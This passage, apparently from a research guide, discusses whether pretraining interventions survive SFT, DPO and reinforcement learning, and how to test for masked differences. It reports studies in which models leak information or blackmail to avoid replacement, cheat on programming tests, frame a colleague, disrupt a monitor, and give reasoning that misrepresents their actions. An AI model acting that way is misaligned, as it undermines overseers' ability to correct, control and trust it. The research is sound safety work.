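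Each copy then went through one or two more stages, and the team varied the share of Democratic answers in the last one. After a second round of SFT, the earlier mixture hardly mattered. A final dataset with 40% to 60% Democratic answers was enough to bring any copy to an even split. After DPO on balanced data, however, each copy stayed close to its earlier preference. Undoing a strong preference required a final dataset in which a clear majority of answers opposed it.

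Some copies never reached an even split, whatever the final mixture. The team counted these for three base models, with 11 copies of each:

| Stages after the first SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO alone or GRPO alone | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

This fits the mathematics of the methods. SFT trains every copy toward the same target, DPO starts from each copy's own preference, and GRPO gives little training signal to a copy that chooses the same option nearly every time.

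But the experiment probably exaggerates the differences between methods. The learning rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO, so SFT may have removed more partly because it took larger steps. In the sequences with both DPO and GRPO, the middle stage used the copy's original mixture. The original preference therefore received two rounds of training, which would make it harder to undo regardless of the method.

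For a pretraining experiment, the result suggests checking which stage last trains on the behaviour under study. The branches will probably end up close together if that stage is SFT, but may stay apart if it is DPO, even though they trained on identical pairs. Liu and colleagues compared the branches only on questions covered by the tuning data, so their results don't show what happens when the last stage trains on something else, such as Tulu 3's mathematics prompts in a study of refusals.

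### Telling a removed difference from a masked one

When two branches score the same after tuning, the difference between them may be gone or only masked. If it is gone, the branches will behave alike in any situation and respond alike to further training. A masked difference could reappear with other prompts, on other tasks or after further training. Comparing the weights doesn't show which is the case, because two branches always have different weights.

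One reliable test in which the difference returns is enough to show that tuning masked it. Showing that tuning removed the difference is much harder, because it could still appear in the next test. Removal becomes more plausible if the difference stays absent across different kinds of tests.

The easiest way to check for a hidden difference is to compare probabilities as well as choices. Two branches might both choose the aligned action on every question, while one gives the misaligned action a probability of 2% and the other 10%. Liu and colleagues found that models with similar, evenly split answers could differ greatly in confidence. On a scale where 1 means that all the probability is on one option, models with balanced SFT scored below 0.25, and models that then went through DPO and GRPO scored above 0.9.

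A model's written reasoning can also show that some earlier training remains. Baines and colleagues repeated their experiment on choosing a ship's crew with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, using reinforcement learning on decisions where the charter and profit agreed. When the model could reason before answering, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options. Sometimes it quoted phrases it had seen only in the midtraining documents, then chose by profit anyway. These quotes show that the model still knew the charter, but it is less clear whether it kept any inclination to follow it, because a model can recall a rule without giving it any weight.

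*Represented but misread* describes a similar separation between the information a model represents internally and the information it uses to answer. Post-training can change what the model uses while leaving the internal representation in place. In that study, 2,000 training examples were enough to change how the model used the information, in either direction.

A more direct check is to undo part of the tuning. If $\theta_{\text{before}}$ and $\theta_{\text{after}}$ are a model's weights before and after a stage, the group can test a model with the weights

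$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the stage's change to keep. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for the last stage. In models where one further stage had reversed the original political preference, this switched 48% to 59% of the answers back to the original side. In models that had the same final preference but had started out neutral, only 11% to 13% of the answers switched.

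The neutral models are an essential comparison because setting $\lambda$ to 0 always restores the earlier model, so some return towards it is unavoidable and doesn't prove much. The large difference between models with different histories is better evidence that the original preference was still affecting the weights. Prompting alone would not have revealed this, since only 1% to 2% of the reversed models' answers switched when the team told them that most people or researchers gave the opposite answer.

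The group should undo the same fraction of the tuning in each branch and plot the gap between branches as $\lambda$, the fraction kept, falls from 1 to 0. If the gap returns at 0.9, undoing a tenth of the tuning is enough to reveal it. If it returns only near 0, the result adds little, since the models are then almost back to their base versions.

Further training is another strong check, provided the control gets the same training. If 2,000 examples can change how a model uses what it knows, they may also teach it a behaviour it never had. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all their models through the same reward-hacking exercise.

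### Null results that settle nothing

Some null results are uninformative even before the question of masking comes up:

- The test showed no difference between the base models. Tuning can't remove a gap that was never there, so a null result on a new chat test needs a matching score from before the tuning or after format-only training.
- Both branches score close to 0% or 100%. A test on which every tuned model refuses every request can't separate them, and the group needs harder or more ambiguous questions.
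- Both branches had some version of the intervention. Equal scores then mean that the two versions ended up equally effective, as with the documents and the question-and-answer pairs about animals.
- Tuning damaged general ability. If replies have become so short or confused that they fail the control questions too, their scores reveal little about values.
- The uncertainty is too large. With one pretraining run and one tuning run per branch, and the noise assumed in the earlier worked example, a measured gap of zero has a 95% interval of about −14 to +14 points. If the base models differed by 10 points, that interval includes complete removal, full retention and a reversal.

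To show that little of the effect survived, the group should decide in advance how small a gap would count as negligible, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. This needs more runs than most groups plan for. With the same assumed noise and five tuning runs per base model, an interval of 5 points either side of zero takes four pretraining runs of each branch.

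## Tuning choices that enlarge a difference or reveal a hidden one

Some tuning stages widen a pretraining difference, and a gap can open between branches that scored alike one stage earlier. A group that tests its branches only once after tuning may report that an intervention had no effect when more training would have revealed one.

### Six branches that looked alike after SFT

The most detailed example is the experiment by Lu and colleagues, whose branches separated only after SFT. The team started from a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint with about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained six copies for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. The copies differed only in this final window of text:

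- general web text
- web text chosen with a different quality filter
- normative text, such as published rules for AI models and discussions of alignment
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then received the same SFT on 100,000 Tulu-style examples and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The SFT data contained refusals, so every branch learned to refuse from the same examples. The DPO pairs favour generally helpful replies and do not target refusal.

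To separate where a branch starts from how much it loses, the team defined two quantities. Let $R_b(\theta)$ be the share of harmful requests in test $b$ that model $\theta$ refuses. The erosion of branch $c$ is its refusal rate after SFT minus its rate after the next stage, and its protection is the erosion of the web branch minus its own:

$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{post}}), \qquad P_b(c) = E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c)$$

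Protection is positive if the branch lost less refusal than the web branch. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that protection also equals the change in the refusal gap between the two branches during the stage, so starting with more refusals doesn't by itself give a branch more protection.

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, averaged over three tests. DPO then lowered both rates, but by different amounts:

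| Test | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety branch went from about one point behind the web branch to about seven points ahead. The choice of scale does not explain this, because the log-odds of refusal, calculated from the averages, also fell more in the web branch (about 1.8) than in the safety branch (about 1.4).

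The branches matched closely after SFT. None differed significantly from the safety branch, but with three tuning runs per branch, only a large difference would have been significant. A test across all six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3, slightly above the 5% threshold of 3.1, so the branches probably differed a little. The small gap between the web and safety branches was in the wrong direction to explain DPO's effect.

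Filtered web text and mathematics did not protect refusals, and normative text helped on two tests and hurt on the third. The normative documents contained more refusal phrases than the safety documents, so the safety branch probably wasn't just repeating phrases it had recently seen. Synthetic educational text protected refusals strongly on XSTest and weakly on AdvBench, and after DPO that branch's overall refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's. Some of the protection may therefore come from something other than safety content.

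Lu and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In a single run of each, DPO changed the weights of the web and safety branches by almost exactly the same relative amount, which rules out small weight changes as the reason the safety branch kept its refusals. A probe for the internal direction associated with refusal did not cleanly separate the two branches, and the mechanism is still unknown.

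### What made the gap larger or smaller

The team repeated the comparison with other kinds of later training. In separate runs, they used GRPO to train the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to solve Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to combine given numbers to reach a target. They also ran DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and repeated the original experiment on Pythia-1B, a model from a different family.

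| Later training | Erosion, web | Erosion, safety | Protection | Safety erosion as a share of web erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 75% |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 75% |
| GRPO, greatest common divisor | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 | 36% |
| GRPO, Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 58% |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 42% |

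A short or gentle stage can make a real difference in susceptibility look negligible. DPO on Arena votes took about 160 updates, compared with 469 for UltraFeedback, and produced a much smaller gap in points between the safety and web branches. But the safety branch lost three-quarters as much as the web branch in both cases.

Both branches ended the GRPO runs at about 59% accuracy on greatest common divisors and 40% on Countdown. This rules out the possibility that one branch kept more refusals because it had learned less arithmetic and so been changed less by training. The Pythia result is somewhat weaker evidence, because its safety branch started almost five points behind its web branch.

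The position of the safety text mattered as well as its content. In a separate comparison, two branches trained on the same filtered web text and the same safety text in opposite orders. Average erosion under DPO was about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first, which was no better than with web text alone. Any intervention that puts its documents early and follows them with midtraining on something else could lose its benefit in the same way.

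The effect also faded as the window became a smaller part of the model's pretraining. The same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. (The first figure differs from the 8.2 above because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.) At 504 billion tokens the standard deviation across runs was 4.5 points, so that result is compatible with no effect. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, a shorter window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none. A small group that adds documents at the end of a short pretraining run will probably see a larger effect than a company that adds the same documents to a much longer run.

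The safety branch also kept refusing more harmless and borderline requests, with a protection of about 13 points on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests such requests. It scored 0.9 points lower on average over four ability tests, mostly because of WinoGrande, and it already had that deficit before DPO. The branches differed weakly at most when a classifier judged whether their replies were harmful. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about what to refuse. In Pythia, though, the two branches refused harmless requests equally often.

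The three runs per branch varied the tuning and evaluation but not the final window, so the error bars exclude chance variation from training in that window. The reversed-order experiment, the version with less repetition of the safety text, and the Pythia repeat all used new windows and gave results in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The finding does not extend to every behaviour, since the ranking of the branches on sycophancy changed with the scoring method, and tests of personality and values showed no consistent pattern.

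### Tuning data that fits more than one rule

Tuning examples often fit several rules. A model's earlier training can determine which rule it learns from them, so identical tuning can turn a small difference between base models into a large one.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two model specs, which are documents describing how a developer's model should behave. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The team trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents about each spec, then gave both copies identical SFT on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences.

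The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers about economics and culture. None of these subjects appeared in the cheese conversations. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly. Tuning both models on the same cheese conversations therefore made the effects of their earlier training more visible.

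Retention above 100% is quite possible if a recipe contains examples that are compatible with both branches' tendencies but do not distinguish between them. This fits the experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which a model followed its charter after tuning on decisions that suited both the charter and profit. An experimenter can look for such examples before the first run. For instance, replies in which an assistant politely declines a request might reflect concern about harm, obedience to a developer or a dislike of certain subjects.

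Li and colleagues also tested a more serious behaviour. A model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking information. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The tuning data contained only single-turn conversations.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
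|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped at every amount of SFT data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. For Qwen2.5-32B, SFT without them needed about 40 times as much data to do as well. But with a lot of data that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents. Either heavy tuning made the documents unnecessary or the test had become too easy to show a difference. Unlike the cheese experiment, these experiments started from models that were already instruction-tuned, so they are weaker evidence about branches that differ before any tuning.

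After training on a spec with bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. The team trained it on documents describing a Gemini with certain good traits, on conversations that demonstrated those traits, or on both. The tests were unlike the training conversations. In one, the model played a therapist, and a simulated client tried over many turns to get it to confirm a delusion. Training on conversations alone improved scores on every alignment test at least mildly. Training on documents improved most scores, often adding to the gain from conversations, but the team spent weeks on versions that gave no benefit or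 damaged the model's abilities.

Early versions of the documents improved the model's knowledge of the traits before they changed its behaviour. When asked to list important principles for an AI, the model named more of the right ones, but it did not reliably follow them in conversation. Testing only whether a tuned model can recite the content of its pretraining documents could therefore overestimate how much of their effect on behaviour survived tuning.

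Planned tests can also miss a real difference between branches. In one version, 26% of replies opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing training examples with that opening lowered the share to 20% but left the delusion score about the same, so the main test couldn't detect this difference between the two versions. Reading or automatically scanning a sample of replies from each branch can find such differences.

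### How reinforcement learning can amplify one pattern

Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces some of the time, and many of those come from patterns in the pretraining text.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) traced this in *Echo Chamber*, using models of 150 million and one billion parameters that they pretrained from scratch. The pretraining text included up to three sets of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM has short Python solutions, OpenMathInstruct1 has a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning, mainly PPO, directly to the base models, using GSM8K questions and rewarding correct final answers.

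The models began by mixing formats and soon used one almost exclusively. In the 150-million-parameter models, this usually happened within the first pass over the questions, at the same time as the largest gain in accuracy. The format that remained was usually the one in which the base model had been most accurate, but not always the one it had used most. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and ended with nearly all of them in the TinyGSM format.

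A second model had twice as many repetitions of OpenMathInstruct1 in its pretraining text. Before reinforcement learning, it used the two formats in similar proportions to the first model, and it was also more accurate with TinyGSM. But reinforcement learning took it in the opposite direction from the first model. It converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy. Comparing the base models' answer formats would have revealed little of this difference.

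A simplified model shows how this process can change the gap between branches. Suppose a model chooses between two formats with fixed accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, and training changes only how often it picks each. If $q$ is the share of answers in the first format and $\eta$ is the learning rate, following the gradient of the average reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = 2\eta\,q(1-q)\,(a_1-a_2)$$

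The more accurate format gains ground from any starting point, but slowly while it is rare, because the model seldom tries it and so seldom earns a reward for it. In this invented example, the first format is the more accurate one. Branch A uses it for 30% of answers at the start and branch B for 10%:

| Length of training | Branch A | Branch B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
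| 1 | 50% | 14% | 36 points |
| 2 | 70% | 21% | 49 points |
| 4.7 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

The gap grows to about 2.4 times its original size, shrinks back to where it started and eventually disappears. A group that stopped at 2 would conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the pretraining difference, while a group that ran the stage much longer would conclude that reinforcement learning removes it. Real models are more complicated because practice with a format also makes them more accurate when using it. That may be how a common but initially weaker format can become dominant.

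Settings and model size also changed the outcome. When Zhao and colleagues made the KL penalty ten times stronger, the model still favoured TinyGSM but kept some answers in ordinary language, with about the same final accuracy. One-billion-parameter models tended to converge on ordinary language instead of TinyGSM, even when ordinary language had been the rarest format at the start. A pilot on a smaller model could therefore be misleading about which format a larger model will favour. GRPO gave the same general result as PPO but was less stable.

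Later work suggests that reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model to one pattern. *Echo Chamber* measured narrowing partly by pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right, and found that it fell slightly by the end of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports the opposite for reinforcement learning applied directly to base checkpoints, and attributes most of the narrowing in ordinary pipelines to the SFT stage that comes before reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible, because the *Echo Chamber* models had trained on millions of solved problems during pretraining, which resembles SFT in some ways. Both studies found that the pretraining mixture strongly influenced what reinforcement learning could achieve.

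*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to choose among strategies in its pretraining data according to the problem. Counting how often each branch uses a strategy could miss this, since two branches might use it equally often but on different problems. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which reinforcement learning strengthens the skills a task needs and leaves unused skills largely intact. If real models behave this way, a pretraining difference unrelated to the rewarded task has a good chance of surviving reinforcement learning.

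### An open reproduction on Olmo 3

Reinforcement learning can also turn knowledge from documents into behaviour. An Anthropic experiment had found that Claude models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Nobody outside the company could repeat it exactly, because the models and training environments were private. In March 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute published an open version. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base models, among others, and trained them in three steps:

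1. Two passes over about 70,000 synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, or about 150 million tokens.
2. SFT on 100,000 examples from the Dolci data, or about 216 million tokens over two passes.
3. Reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO on programming problems where cheating was possible, with no KL penalty.

Before reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents mentioned the specific methods 25–30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for models without the documents. But the models trained on the documents very rarely cheated when the prompt contained no hints. Both Olmo models reliably learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. A comparison that ended with SFT would have shown a difference in knowledge but almost none in behaviour.

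The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The team ran reinforcement learning with two random seeds for each model and tested the results on several kinds of misalignment:

| Model | Overall misalignment score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

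The two 7-billion-parameter runs differ by less than 3 points overall but by 26 points on one test, and the order reverses on another. Two runs give only a very rough estimate of the noise, but a gap of 26 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18. If that were typical, the difference between two branches on this test would have a standard error of 26 points with one run each and about 12 points with five runs each. A single run of reinforcement learning per branch is therefore not enough to compare branches on such a test.

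Golechha and colleagues isolated the effect of learning to cheat by comparing these models with controls that had the same reinforcement learning but no opportunity to cheat. The 32-billion-parameter model scored significantly worse than its control. The evidence for the 7-billion-parameter model was less clear because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. To isolate the effect of the documents, a group would need to put a branch trained without them through the same environment.

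In separate runs where the prompt described the methods, Olmo models trained with a higher KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The team is cautious about this result because it rests on few runs. A group that compares branches by their written reasoning should still check that the reasoning matches what the model does.

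Golechha and colleagues list several ways their pipeline differs from a realistic one. They did not mix the documents with ordinary text, they used a short SFT stage, and they left out DPO. They also chose most of the tested checkpoints by hand, just after cheating peaked, so the figures reflect that point in training.

### Further fine-tuning as a test

To look for a hidden difference before the next stage of a recipe, a group can add a stage of its own, such as a short round of fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, and see whether the branches change in the same way.

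In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text. For some models, they also included part of a music dataset in the pretraining data. They then trained every model on the music data until its loss on held-out music text stopped improving, and after that on 200 million tokens of chemistry data.

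Just after the music stage, where most experiments stop, the models predicted music text about equally well, regardless of how much of it was in their pretraining data. After the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure to music text predicted it better than the others.

Early exposure also increased the total amount of music data, so the team ran a second version in which every model saw each music document exactly once. Timing still made a difference. Moving some of the documents into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the music stage but better at it after the chemistry stage. The main comparison's result also held for instruction data, and a similar pattern appeared at one billion parameters.

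The team's explanation uses a simplified linear network that, like the one in Springer and colleagues' work, learns the strongest features of its data first. Suppose a feature useful only for music has strength $\beta$ in the music data. If music makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining text, the feature's effective strength there is $\alpha\beta$. If this exceeds a threshold, the network learns the feature during pretraining, and the music stage can build on it. Chemistry text doesn't activate the feature, so the chemistry stage doesn't change it. Without early exposure, the feature starts at zero and stays there. The network can then improve at music only by changing features it shares with other subjects, and chemistry training overwrites those changes.

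In this kind of test, a branch can appear to remember more simply because it learned less of the new subject. To control for this, Feng and colleagues repeated the last stage at many learning rates and plotted music loss against chemistry loss. Early exposure gave a lower music loss at the same chemistry loss, so the result wasn't an artefact of one learning rate. They measured only prediction loss and used only supervised training for the last stage, so the result may not carry over to refusals or to reinforcement learning.

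*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used further fine-tuning to test safety. The 1.7-billion-parameter models each trained on 600 billion tokens, with safety material introduced at the start, after 20% or 60% of the run, or never. The researchers measured how often the base models complied with harmful requests, then measured again after instruction tuning and after a further fine-tuning pass over GSM8K's math problems, which are unrelated to safety.

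The start times differed most clearly after the mathematics stage, when the 20% start was the safest under ordinary sampling. Before that stage, the 60% start had also looked like a good choice. However, the shaded error ranges cover repeated sampling from the models, not repeated training. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, but the researchers point out that more material did not consistently give a safer model, which suggests that quantity is not the whole explanation.

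### Whether tuned models return to their pretraining

One theory predicts that further training should bring hidden differences back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, the source of the elasticity argument that Tice and colleagues cite, compare a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. A stiff spring stretches less than a soft one under the same force, and in the theory a large dataset acts as the stiff spring. When a little new training disturbs the model, the change in how well it fits each earlier dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

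$$|\mathcal{D}_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{D}_i) \approx \text{constant}$$

Here $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and the dataset. With 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of tuning, the model's predictions would move 125 times as far from the tuning data as from the pretraining data. Each branch would move back towards its own base model, and the original difference between the branches would return.

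Ji and colleagues support this with two experiments. In the first, they saved models at successive points of SFT and trained them on each other's outputs. Training a later model on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower training loss than the reverse in every comparison. In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (positive film reviews or safe replies), then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

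These results show that tuning is easy to undo, but they are weaker evidence that models return to their pretrained behaviour. The second experiment trained the models on bad behaviour, so they may just have learned it. A better test would train on neutral data and check whether each model moves towards its own base scores. Tice and colleagues came close to this in a larger follow-up and found no such return. The theory also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, and the team did not test it over a full cycle of pretraining and alignment.

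*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and argues that examples should trigger the return most strongly when the tuned model's predictions differ most from the target text. If so, two fine-tuning sets of equal size could reveal very different amounts of a hidden difference, and finding no difference after tuning on easy, familiar data would be weak evidence that none exists.

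### How to add a further training stage

The extra stage should start from saved checkpoints, so that the main comparison stays as it was. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Choose training that doesn't address the behaviour.** For a study of refusals, mathematics problems or arithmetic with GRPO are good choices. Harmful examples would mostly test how quickly each branch learns from them. Search the data for the behaviour first.
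2. **Set the strength on the control alone.** Try two or three learning rates or lengths and pick one that lowers the control's score by roughly 10 to 30 points. A much smaller drop can't reveal a difference in erosion, and a much larger one risks a floor effect. When the aim is to bring out a behaviour that both branches lack, choose a setting where the control learns the new task without losing general ability.
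3. **Fix the setting and run every branch.** Treat the branches identically, as in the main comparison, with at least three shared seeds, or five or more for reinforcement learning. Save about five checkpoints along the way, because a gap can open and close again during a stage.
4. **Check that the branches learned the new task equally well.** If they didn't, repeat the stage at several learning rates and compare the branches at the same level of performance on the new task.
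5. **Include a branch that should make no difference.** Any two models drift apart a little under further training. A second copy of the control with another pretraining seed, or one that ended on a different sample of web text, shows how much drift is normal.
6. **Calculate erosion and protection for each seed.** As with retention, report both scales and the underlying scores. For refusals, include harmless requests, so that a general habit of refusing isn't mistaken for better judgement.

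The base-model scores help to interpret a gap that appears only at the end. This table assumes that the branches scored the same after the recipe and that the runs were precise enough to detect a gap that matters:

| Base models | After the extra stage | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different, in the same direction | Tuning had masked the original difference |
| Different | Different, in the opposite direction | The branches respond differently to training; the original difference may be gone |
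| Same | Different | Pretraining changed how the branches respond to training, not how they behaved at first |
| Different | Same | Tuning removed the difference, or this kind of training doesn't reveal it |

The group can choose between the two explanations in the last row by repeating the stage with a different method, such as DPO if the first attempt used SFT.

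## Cheaper substitutes for a full pipeline run

Tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, but a group still revising its documents may have a dozen candidate branches, and running the whole recipe on each with several seeds would slow every revision. Substitutes that use less compute can shorten the list, but they all leave out part of the tuning, so they can miss erosion or amplification that a full run would reveal.

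### Grafting an update onto a tuned model

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a method they call grafting. The group trains a base model on its documents, records how the weights changed, and adds that change to an existing tuned version of the same base model. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights before and after tuning, and $\Delta$ is the change from the documents, then

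$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The right-hand side looks like the real pipeline, with the documents first and the tuning after them. But in a real pipeline, tuning starts from the changed model. If $U(\theta)$ is the update that the recipe produces when it starts from weights $\theta$, the graft differs from the real result by

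$$\theta_{\text{real}} - \theta_{\text{graft}} = U(\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta) - U(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Grafting assumes that this difference is negligible, so that the two updates do not interact. That is a big assumption for a study of retention, because it rules out tuning removing any of $\Delta$. A grafted model differs from the original tuned model by exactly $\Delta$, just as the two base models do. A graft can therefore show whether the effect is visible in a tuned model, but not whether it would have survived the tuning.

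### Grafting compared with direct training

The usual shortcut is to train the tuned model directly on the documents. Nutter and colleagues compared this with grafting, using four behaviours from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden habits such as promoting themselves or favouring animal welfare. To check for side effects, they asked the models whether things were real or fictional and recorded the probability of "real". Belief separation is the average probability for real things, such as penicillin, minus the average for made-up names unrelated to the documents.

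| Measure | Qwen3-14B, untouched | Direct | Grafted | Llama-3.3-70B, untouched | Direct | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in things the documents invented | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Belief separation | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Strength of preferences between pairs of items | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Behavioural expression, as scored by a judge | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

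Both methods taught the content of the documents, but direct training did much more damage beyond that content. After direct training, Qwen3-14B put the chance that Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real at 53%, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% in the original model. Starting each document with a special tag largely prevented this confusion, but it also lowered behavioural expression by about 13 points in the directly trained models and 10 in the grafted ones.

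The drawback of grafting is clearest in Llama-3.3-70B, where grafting raised behavioural expression by 15 points over the untouched model and direct training raised it by 47. The grafted model had clearly learned the documents, since its belief in the invented claims in them was 98%. A group could easily mistake its lower expression for a pretraining effect that had mostly vanished in tuning, but the update had never been through tuning.

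A further round of training on conversations reduced the deficit from 32 points to 2. This round mainly taught the models to hide the behaviour, but some conversations demonstrated it. Those conversations may have helped the grafted model express what it had already learned, but they could also have taught it part of the behaviour again.

Grafts can also fail to show an effect at their normal strength. When the team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B directly on bad medical advice, 15% of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. A graft of the same training gave 0.13%, but multiplying the update by three raised the rate to 15.8%, with most replies still coherent. Before discarding a branch because its graft shows no effect, a group should check that the model learned the documents' facts and try a few larger multipliers. Larger multipliers don't always help, since stronger updates quickly broke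 the models in the team's experiments with false facts.

### Grafting compared with real midtraining

Nutter and colleagues also ran the slower procedure that grafting is meant to replace. They midtrained the Qwen3-14B base model on 13.6 million tokens of animal-welfare documents and an equal amount of educational web text, then tuned it on 200,000 conversations. The control had only web text in midtraining. For the graft, they added the difference between the two midtrained models to the tuned control:

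$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{control, post}} + (\theta_{\text{documents}} - \theta_{\text{control}})$$

This version, the anchored graft, suits an experiment with branches because it subtracts the effect of the ordinary text that both models saw. The scores are averages over two seeds:

| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Direct | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural expression | 29 | 46 | 66 | 72 |
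| GSM8K | 82% | 92% | 3% | 65% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5% | 7% | 47% | 32% |

On GSM8K and refusals of harmless requests, the graft was closer to the midtrained model than direct training was, though a clear gap remained. But it overstated the effect on behaviour, raising expression by 44 points over the control, compared with 17 for real midtraining. Since grafting gave too strong an effect here and a surprisingly weak one in Llama-3.3-70B, a group can't apply a standard correction to its grafted scores.

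The overstatement was larger still in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Cho and colleagues had midtrained on documents about a constitution of values. The test was a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone:

| Stage | Control | Midtrained | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19% | 0% | |
| After SFT | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

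The graft made the documents appear to fix the problem almost completely, but in the real pipeline they lost most of their benefit during SFT. With 400 samples per model, the remaining 5.5-point gap after SFT could be due to chance, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 12.5-point gap after reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues recommend grafting to see the direction of an effect, not to replace the full run, and the evidence supports that limited use.

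Grafting is convenient with Olmo 3 because Ai2 publishes a checkpoint for each stage. The team trained one update on the midtrained 32-billion-parameter model and added it to all the later checkpoints. On the final Instruct model, this gave a belief separation of 69.5, close to the untouched model's 72.1. Updates trained on any of the tuned checkpoints lowered it to between 42 and 49. These grafts don't measure erosion, though, because the update never goes through SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

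### Chat vectors and earlier weight arithmetic

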